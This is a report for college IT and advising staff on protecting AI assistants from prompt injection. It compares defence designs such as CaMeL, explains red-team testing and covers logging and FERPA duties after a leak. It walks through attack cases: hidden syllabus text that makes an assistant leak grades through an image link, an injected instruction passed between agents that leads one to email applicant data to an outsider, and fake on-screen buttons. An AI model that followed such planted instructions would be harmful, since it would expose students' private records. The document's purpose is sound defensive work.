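In 2026, three research groups ran CaMeL on the 97 harmless tasks and compared it with their own designs. The comparisons appear in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), *SecureClaw* (2026) and work by Nikolaou and colleagues.

| Test | Model | No defence | CaMeL | The group's own design |
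|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% | 62.9% |
| *SecureClaw* | Not given | Not given | 29.9% | 60.8% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 50.5% | 52.6% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in the two tests that included attacks. Without a defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 41.5% of the time. However, CaMeL completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended model. This comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL, because Hu and colleagues gave its planner three tries instead of the usual ten to save money. They report that the original paper got a task completion rate of about 35% with this model.

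In the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, some of the losses came from CaMeL's policies, which blocked at least 17 of the 97 tasks even though nobody was attacking. Another 22 tasks failed because the plan, though allowed by the policies of both CaMeL and the rival design, didn't do what the user wanted. A better planner might fix those. CaMeL completed 28 of 40 tasks in the office workspace, the environment closest to an advisor's work, but only 6 of 21 in Slack. Some Slack tasks require the assistant to take an email address from someone's website and use it, which a strict policy forbids.

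CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks that several cooperating agents carry out. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so the drop comes only from having to plan in advance. Policies that block calls would reduce task completion further.

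The planner must also be given the format of each tool's output in advance, because it has to write code to process that output before seeing any. A vendor would have to document the output format of every lookup in the student information system. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job.

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, separation adds little security to the best models. In a version of the benchmark adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded in none of 949 cases against undefended GPT-5.5 and in 1.5% against Claude Fable 5. The stronger argument for CaMeL is its protection against attackers who adapt. Rewriting an injection defeated most of the filters Nasr and colleagues tested, but an injection cannot add a line to a program the privileged model has already written, however it is worded.

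This protection depends on building the whole design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified "CaMeL-style" check that set a policy from the user's request and applied it to the commands an agent tried to run. The check left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, and it did not measurably reduce successful attacks. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, but a college should still ask a vendor that advertises a CaMeL-style product which parts of CaMeL the product includes.

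### Simpler patterns for particular tasks

Many advising tasks don't need a new program for every request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the two-model design and CaMeL's approach, which they call code-then-execute. The other four are simpler, and each suits some part of advising.

| Pattern | How it works | Advising example | What it can't do well |
|---|---|---|---|
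| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions and never reads the results | Showing a student their holds | Answer questions nobody prepared for |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading any data | Emailing today's appointments to a supervisor | Choose the next step from what a document contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only restricted answers | Comparing a dozen syllabuses | Report details that no answer field covers |
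| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Explaining a catalogue rule | Fit the answer to the student's wording |

Ocelot's chatbot already comes close to an action selector because it gives prepared replies. If a model never reads a student's record, text in that record can't redirect it.

Map-reduce would suit the advisor with a dozen syllabuses to review. A separate model could read each file and return the number of credit hours and whether the course included laboratory work, and ordinary software could put the answers in a table. Hidden text in the transfer student's file could change a "no" to a "yes" for that course, but it couldn't affect the answers for the other eleven. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about software that screens résumés. An applicant who hides instructions in a résumé can improve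 its ranking, as they could by lying in visible text, but they can't get other candidates marked down.

Jacob and colleagues developed a broader version of this restriction. The quarantined model may send the privileged model numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text, so an attacker can't use it to pass along a written instruction. One of their test cases was an assistant that arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of suggested times chosen from fixed slots. The privileged model compares them with the user's calendar, and a separate model writes the reply without seeing the original messages.

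They tested this with 100 simulated pairs of people, in which an attacker tried to get private calendar details into the assistant's emails. None of the attacks succeeded, nor did any in their tests on shopping and software repair. The meeting assistant is almost the same as one that books advising appointments. A student could still lie about when they were free, but couldn't make the assistant reveal who else the advisor was meeting.

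### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for deciding when a design needs more protection. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property includes making changes as well as sending data out. The rule therefore covers an assistant that could drop a student from a course, even if it can't send data out.

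The fictional staff assistant has all three properties. The college could remove one by opening uploads in a session that can't send email or other data, or by letting the assistant email only trusted recipients. It could also keep uploads out of any session that can reach other students' records. Meta allows an agent to switch between permitted combinations during a session if the change blocks the attacker's path. For example, an assistant could search the web, then permanently lose outside communication before it opened a student's record.

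The rule is coarse, though easy to apply to a product description. An assistant that reads outside text and posts announcements, but can't reach private data or sensitive systems, has only two of the properties. It could still send thousands of students a false deadline. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation, and that a design can follow the rule and still fail if users approve requests without reading them.

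### Newer designs

Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent allows a little more risk so that the assistant can change its plan as it works. One agent reads everything but can't take actions. It sends short hints to a second agent, which can act but sees no untrusted text except those hints. On AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters, Twin Agent completed about as many tasks as the undefended model, and 0.1% of attacks succeeded.

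Twin Agent's security depends on a filter that checks each hint and on the observation that short injections rarely work on strong models. Hu and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee. Attacks they designed against the system itself succeeded in 11 of 232 software-repair tasks (4.7%). None of the 11 succeeded again when each was rerun five times, so luck played a part. The software-repair version also cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. An email address and a brief order would easily fit into 200 characters, so a college should treat Twin Agent as a strong filter, not as the kind of boundary that CaMeL provides.

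*SecureClaw* also lets the assistant decide its next step as it goes. It completed 59 of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, against CaMeL's 29, but unlike CaMeL it didn't stop every attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied a different problem that arises when one agent delegates work to another. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database reached the coordinator, which correctly handled it as data. But the coordinator then included the summary, and the instruction with it, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

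Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps the labels attached when data moves from one agent to another. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra step lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Colleges that buy a records agent from one vendor and a messaging agent from another could have this problem even if each product is secure on its own.

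Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any of it runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring staff approval before the assistant removes a hold. CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time, so they can't easily express such a rule. Some other rules can only be checked while the program runs, because nobody knows in advance who will have access to a particular file.

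Some agents operate software by looking at the screen and clicking, which a college might want for an old registration system that other programs can't connect to. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, even when scored on its best of five attempts.

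### What separation leaves open

None of these designs can ensure that a document is true, so the false claim about laboratory work could still reach the summary even if every label and policy worked correctly. Labels could at least let the software mark the summary as based on a student's upload, so that an advisor would know to check the original before granting credit.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's designers wrote 28 policies for tools that change something in AgentDojo's four small environments, plus rules for labelling the output of 46 other tools. A college would need to decide who may read advising notes, aid documents and accommodation letters, and revise those decisions when staff or rules change. If the policies are too strict, advisors will get frequent approval requests and may stop reading them. CaMeL's designers acknowledge both problems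 in a passage that Willison quotes, and they say they have not solved prompt injection. Willison hopes that good default policies and a clear interface will make the approach practical.

Planning in advance works badly when the request is open-ended. If an advisor types "do what the registrar's email asks", the privileged model can't write the program, because only the email contains the steps. Hu and colleagues make a similar criticism about long tasks in which each result determines what to try next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that an email and calendar assistant should rarely need to choose its actions based on untrusted text, so most requests would still work. Foerster and colleagues, who include two of CaMeL's designers, argue that many tasks depend less on unexpected information than they seem to, and that better planners will make the approach more useful without weakening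 its security. The smaller losses for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 support that prediction, but those models still lost about 13 points.

Hostile content can also influence which part of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for closing such notices, so it clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website. As defenses, they tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but some attacks got past both. They argue that the attacker can choose only among actions already in the plan, which people or other software can inspect before it runs.

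A similar trick can leak information through a side channel, a route the designers didn't intend to carry data. Suppose a program gives the quarantined model the syllabus and another advisee's grades, asks whether the course looks adequate, and then emails the transfer student one of two standard letters. Hidden text could make the answer depend on whether that advisee failed chemistry. Neither letter contains private data, so both would pass a check on their contents, but the choice of letter reveals whether the advisee failed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels miss this leak if they track data but not the decisions made with it. Each message reveals only one yes-or-no fact, but that can be enough to harm a student.

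Errors can also leak information, since a program that stops on one value and continues on another reveals something about the value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's error handling, among other features, makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow. The simplest protection on a campus is to keep other students' records out of any program that reads an upload.

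### Which pattern fits which assistant

A public question-and-answer bot with only public documents already satisfies the Rule of Two, and CaMeL would add overhead for little benefit. Context minimisation is enough for questions where a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The bot can use the student's message to find the relevant catalogue passage, discard the message, and show or summarise only that passage. Students would get more generic answers and might have to work out how a rule applies to them. A false passage in the college's own pages would still reach students.

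For a logged-in student, an action selector can handle holds, balances, grades and deadlines, while the software takes the student's identity from the login. A quarantined model with no access to the student's record can read course files and web pages. With this split, the assistant can't answer some questions that require both the record and outside text, such as which courses on another college's website would fit the student's remaining requirements. It could still answer some of these by passing course numbers and credit hours from the website as fixed values to ordinary software, which would compare them with the degree audit.

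Staff assistants need the most separation, but it barely affects their most common document task. A quarantined model that has only the syllabus can summarise it as well as the full assistant can. Map-reduce suits a stack of transfer applications, but it drops details that the form has no field for. The college could reserve CaMeL for tasks in which the assistant has to read a student's text, use other records and send something. It should probably expect at least one in eight of these tasks to fail with a strong model, and perhaps half with a cheaper one. Advisors would also have to make more specific requests, such as "find the student's holds and draft an email explaining them" instead of "sort out whatever this student needs".

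## Testing an assistant and responding to a leak

A college can find out whether its assistant's permissions, filters and separation work together only by attacking the assistant. Published attack success rates for models aren't enough to show this, because whether an attack succeeds also depends on the college's own tools, permissions and chat window.

### Building a copy to attack

The college should test a copy of the assistant that can't reach real students. The copy should have the same model, operator instructions, tools and chat window as the live assistant, but connect to a student information system filled with invented students. If the vendor supplies a practice version, the college should ask how it differs from the live product. For example, a practice version that blocks outside images could pass a test that the live product would fail. The college also needs the vendor's written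 permission to test the vendor's servers.

Each invented student's records contain values that exist nowhere else, such as a surname made of random letters. Security staff call these values canaries. If a canary turns up outside the copy, data has leaked, and the canary identifies the record it came from. Using different canaries in a student's grades, advising notes and aid file also shows which system the data came from.

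The testers then set up the places where an attacker would collect data: a web server, an outside email account, a shared folder and a second student's login. They should read every request that reaches their server, rather than only searching these places for exact markers, because a model can disguise data. They should also leave the server running after each session, since one of the ReLeak attacks sent its data up to eight minutes after the conversation ended.

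### Attacks and harmless tasks

The test should cover all of the assistant's entry points. For each, one tester plants the text and another makes an ordinary request as the user.

| Entry point | The user's request | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded syllabus | Summarise this file | Another student's marker reaches the test server |
| Email | Which messages need a reply today? | A marker leaves, or the assistant sends an unrequested message |
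| Inquiry form | Draft an answer to this applicant | Another applicant's marker appears in the draft |
| Discussion post | When is the lab report due? | The assistant gives the planted date |
| Public web page | Summarise this course description | The assistant saves the planted text to its memory |
| Calendar invitation | What's on tomorrow? | The assistant cancels an appointment |
| Pre-filled link | None; the user only clicks | The prompt runs before the user presses Enter |
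| Chat box | The attacker is the user | A classmate's marker appears in the answer |

The testers should record how far each attack got, even if nothing leaked. Suppose the model requests other students' grades in 40 of 300 trials, and the chat window blocks the outgoing image every time. The college has lost no data, but it is relying on one rule about images.

Published attacks are a good start, but testers also need time to study the ones that fail and rewrite them. Deep and colleagues' results suggest that an afternoon is too short. The testers should know how the defences work, because a determined attacker might. They should also run each attack several times, because a model can respond differently to identical input.

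The college also needs to measure how much its defences reduce the assistant's usefulness, because otherwise an assistant that refused every upload would get a perfect score. Testers could run 200 harmless tasks with the defences on and then off, counting completed tasks, wrongful refusals and approval prompts. The set should include difficult cases, such as a syllabus with instructions for students to email the instructor, a transcript in Portuguese, and a registrar's message with steps to follow.

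A test result applies only to the version that the college tested. Zach Rossmiller, the chief information officer at the University of Montana, says in EdTech Magazine's *AI in Higher Education* (2026) that when an approved vendor adds an AI feature, his team disables it until a second review establishes how it handles data. This rule is sensible, and the review could include rerunning a saved set of attacks.

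### What a clean result proves

Suppose that none of n attacks succeeds. If each has probability p of succeeding and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so

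p ≈ 3/n

| Trials with no success | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A single successful attack in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the success rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Even a 1% success rate is a serious risk if an attacker can try many times.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers write ten texts and run each 30 times, they have 300 trials but have sampled only ten texts. If all ten fail every time, as many as 26% of similar texts could still work.

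The bound covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. Three hundred failed attacks in English are little evidence about attacks in Portuguese and no evidence about techniques that haven't been invented yet, and more trials of the same kind don't help. The college can check permissions directly by looking up which records the assistant's database account can read.

### What the logs must hold

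If a leak still happens, staff have to trace the leaked data back to the text that triggered the leak. A saved chat usually omits most of the steps in between.

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Who was using the assistant? | The user, the account its tools used, the time and the model |
| Where did the instruction come from? | Every file or passage in the context, with its source and extracted text |
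| What did the model request? | Every tool call with its exact contents, including refused calls |
| What did it receive? | The students and fields that each call returned |
| What left? | The unformatted answer, plus every web address, email recipient and shared file |
| Did anyone approve it? | The approval prompt as displayed, and the user's choice |

The extracted text is important because someone who opens the original PDF may not see white letters. An attacker can also edit a web page after the assistant has read it.

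These logs are sensitive because they contain whatever the assistant read. They may put grades, aid details and advising notes in one place, where a technician could see more than any advisor can. They also contain the hostile text, so a staff member who asks an AI assistant to summarise the logs might trigger the attack again.

One compromise is to keep two logs. The first would record which fields the assistant fetched for which student, but not their values, much like the field-level access logs in the Brandeis study. The second would hold the full text for perhaps 90 days, in a store that few people can open and no assistant can search. If the college discovered a leak after six months, it would know which records the assistant had read but might not be able to tell which ones had leaked.

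Privacy advice can conflict with the need to preserve evidence of a leak. Justin Miller, who teaches cyber studies at the University of Tulsa, told EdTech Magazine that vendors should keep as little student data as possible, preferably deleting it right after each session. That leaves less for a thief to take from the vendor, but it also destroys evidence, so a college that follows his advice should have the vendor send it the logs first. Miller also recommends asking AI vendors about training on student data, retention, and who owns the output. A college worried about injection should also ask which tools the assistant can call and which outside addresses it can contact.

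### The first steps after a leak

Two days after reading the syllabus summary, the advisor mentions the broken image to the help desk. A technician finds the image's address in the saved answer and notices that it ends in a student number and a grade.

The college first has to stop further leaks. It turns off record lookups, email, file creation and outside images for every advisor's assistant, and cancels the assistant's access tokens. Disabling one advisor's account wouldn't be enough, because the same injected text may be in other uploads. The assistant can still answer general questions from public documents. The college should keep the conversation and the file as evidence.

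Meanwhile, another staff member suspends automatic deletion of the logs, asks the vendor in writing to do the same, and copies the syllabus, mail records and network records to a restricted store. The staff member contacts the vendor early because the vendor's logs may expire first.

The college then identifies the affected students. Its logs show that the assistant fetched the grades of about 300 students, but the image address contains only one student's number and grade. The college can therefore show that one grade leaked, and it has no sign that the others did. Before concluding that only one grade leaked, staff check every other address, message and file from the session. They also search other uploads and mailboxes for the same outside address, and look for altered records and memories planted in the assistant.

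### What FERPA requires

Most US colleges have to follow FERPA because they receive federal education money, even if only through their students' grants and loans. *34 CFR Part 99*, the U.S. Department of Education regulation that implements the law, generally requires a college to get a student's written consent before it discloses identifiable information from an education record. The student must sign and date the consent, which must specify the records, the purpose and the recipient. Disclosure includes letting someone access the information as well as sending it.

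There are exceptions. A college can designate details such as names, email addresses and majors as directory information, which it may release without individual consent. Grades don't qualify. Colleges usually give vendors access under another exception, for "school officials", which covers a contractor that meets three conditions:

- It does work for which the college would otherwise use employees.
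- The college directly controls how it uses and maintains the records.
- It uses the records only for the purpose of the disclosure and follows the limits on passing them on.

An advising vendor often sends the context to a separate company that runs the model, so the college's contract needs to cover that company too.

The college must also use "reasonable methods" to ensure that officials can access only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. It can rely on an administrative policy instead of technical controls, but the policy has to be effective. An operator instruction telling the model to protect other students' records would be weak evidence that it is.

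FERPA also requires colleges to record who received a student's information and their legitimate interest in it, and to keep that entry for as long as they keep the student's record. Colleges don't have to record ordinary access by school officials, but they do have to record a theft. Thompson Hine's *The PowerSchool Cyber Attack FERPA and Data Breach Reporting Compliance* (2025), a law firm's note on a breach at a school-software company, quotes the Department as saying that FERPA gives it no authority to require direct notice to students. In the syllabus case, the college would still have to add an entry to one student's file, possibly with an unknown recipient, and that student could ask to see it.

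Students can't sue a college under FERPA, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The U.S. Department of Education's Student Privacy Policy Office investigates instead, and the Department must seek voluntary compliance before any enforcement action, according to its *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008). If a college still doesn't comply, the Department can withhold payments, seek a cease and desist order, or end the college's eligibility for funding, under eCFR's *§ 99.67 How does the Secretary enforce decisions?* If the Department finds that a vendor improperly passed records on, the college must deny that vendor access to identifiable student records for at least five years, which would be extremely disruptive if the vendor runs the college's email or student information system.

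The FERPA regulation's last listed amendment is from 2011, before these assistants existed. The Department of Education planned to propose revisions in January 2026, according to EDUCAUSE's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025). Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) reports a later target of September. The revisions would cover the definition of education records, disclosures to vendors, and enforcement. Nixon Peabody thinks the proposal might let students sue colleges, though courts may not accept a right to sue that Congress didn't put in the statute. The Department doesn't appear to have published the proposal by early December.

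Federal agencies increasingly cite student privacy laws in disputes with school districts, according to Walsh's *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* (2026). In February, the U.S. Department of Education also wrote to college presidents with concerns about a voting study that used data from more than 1,000 institutions (*SPPO DCL to IHEs Regarding NSLVE*, 2026). Neither matter involves AI or a security breach, so they don't show how the Department would treat a prompt injection.

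### Whom a college has to tell

FERPA requires the college to record a leak, but other laws may require the college to report it. The table compares these laws, using the leaked grade as the example.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the college must do | For one leaked grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA | A disclosure to an outsider | Record it with the student's records | Applies |
| Safeguards Rule | Someone acquires unencrypted customer information on 500 or more people | Tell the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days of discovery | Doesn't apply |
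| State breach laws | Often a name together with a Social Security or bank account number | Tell the people affected, and sometimes a state office | Probably doesn't apply |
| GDPR, in the European Union | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible | May apply if the college is subject to the GDPR |

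The Safeguards Rule is a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulation on how financial institutions protect customer information. It covers colleges because of their role in student aid. A 2023 amendment added a duty to report breaches (Federal Trade Commission, *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, 2023), which colleges have had to follow since 13 May 2024 (EDUCAUSE, *FTC Publishes Final Breach Reporting Requirements Under the Safeguards Rule*, 2023). The FTC planned to make the reports public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023).

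Limiting the assistant's access therefore affects the college's legal duties as well as the damage from a leak. An attack through a service account that can read 20,000 aid records could reach the threshold of 500, while an attack confined to one advisor's 300 students can't by itself.

Encrypted data doesn't count towards the threshold if nobody has compromised the key, but this would rarely help after a prompt injection. The student information system decrypts a record before the assistant reads it, so the attacker receives readable data.

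The rule also presumes that someone who gained unauthorised access to data acquired it, as Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Updates Safeguards Rule with Data Breach Notification Requirement* (2023) explains. A college can rebut this presumption with reliable evidence that nobody took the data. Good logs might provide that evidence for records that entered the assistant's context but never left it. Without such logs, the college may have to report every record the assistant fetched.

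Every US state has a breach-notification law, with its own definitions and deadlines. The students' home states often determine which laws apply, so one leak of aid forms could fall under dozens of laws.

Some federal duties are less clear. Campus Technology's *What to Know About ED's New Stance on Data Breach Reporting* (2018) described fines of up to $56,789 per violation for colleges that didn't report breaches directly to the Department of Education. A college should check what the Department requires now. It should also check whom to contact, since Blake (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Moves to Consolidate Student Aid Data at Treasury* that the Treasury plans to take over several student-aid databases.

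A federal rule on reporting cyber incidents may add another duty. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, expected to finalise the rule in May 2026. EDUCAUSE objected that the proposed version covered the whole higher education sector. A separate plan to set cybersecurity standards for student-aid data disappeared from the government's agenda in 2025, although the student-aid office still intended to introduce requirements eventually.

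### Whether an injected disclosure violates FERPA

FERPA's regulations don't mention prompt injection, and neither the Department of Education nor any court appears to have decided whether a disclosure caused by prompt injection violates the law.

The definition of disclosure supports the view that the leak counts as one. It covers release "by any means" and doesn't require the college to have intended the release. The college connected the assistant to the grades, and the assistant sent a student's grade to a stranger without the student's consent.

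FERPA penalises colleges that have a "policy or practice" of permitting improper releases, and a single theft that the college tried to prevent is hard to describe that way. The U.S. Department of Education's *Data Security* page describes the disclosures in data breaches as "potentially" violating FERPA, and explains that the law requires reasonable methods but no specific security controls. In its training slides for a breach exercise, the Department asks participants, "Is this a FERPA violation or a data breach?"

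Whether a college's methods were reasonable would probably depend on its precautions and its response to the leak. A college would have trouble defending its methods if it gave a chatbot every student's record and never tested it. It would have a much better case if it limited each session to the open file, kept its test results and closed the leak quickly.

The advisor has a legitimate educational interest in each advisee's grades when advising that student, but in the syllabus case the assistant was summarising a transfer syllabus, which requires no grades. If the Department looked at the purpose of each lookup, it could decide that the assistant had improper access even before any grade left the college.

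### What university guidelines cover

Universities' public guidance on AI says little about attacks like this. *Analyzing Security and Privacy Challenges in Generative AI Usage Guidelines* (Ng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined 46 documents from 43 universities in 12 countries, collected between June and December 2024. Two researchers independently coded 22 of the universities' guidelines. Their agreement score was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

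Most universities recognised that AI tools could expose personal data, but they described the data inconsistently. Some used "confidential", "proprietary" and "restricted" together without explaining the differences. Others gave clearer rules. The University of California, Berkeley allowed medium-sensitivity information in Google's Gemini but only low-sensitivity information in Microsoft's Copilot, possibly because it had different agreements with the two companies.

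Security got less attention than privacy, and the guidelines seldom related it to academic work. Cornell University discussed jailbreaking, but its concern was that students might use it to get homework answers. Licensing agreements mainly addressed the risk that a vendor would train its models on student data. These agreements are worth having, but they wouldn't stop an assistant from sending grades to an attacker.

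The guidelines also placed much of the responsibility on individuals. The University of California, Los Angeles, for example, made users responsible for learning about the tools' risks and closely reviewing their output. Reviewing output can catch a wrong deadline, but not a leak like the one in the syllabus case. Some universities handled more of the work centrally. The University of Chicago required a security review before anyone acquired AI software that handles confidential data, even if the software was free.

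Ng and colleagues recommend that universities keep looking for new risks after buying a product and respond quickly to harm. Their sample included only public guidance in English, mostly from highly ranked universities. Universities may have stricter internal rules, and many have probably revised their guidance since 2024. Ng and colleagues expect the same problems to be worse where money and technical staff are scarce, so smaller colleges may have less protection.
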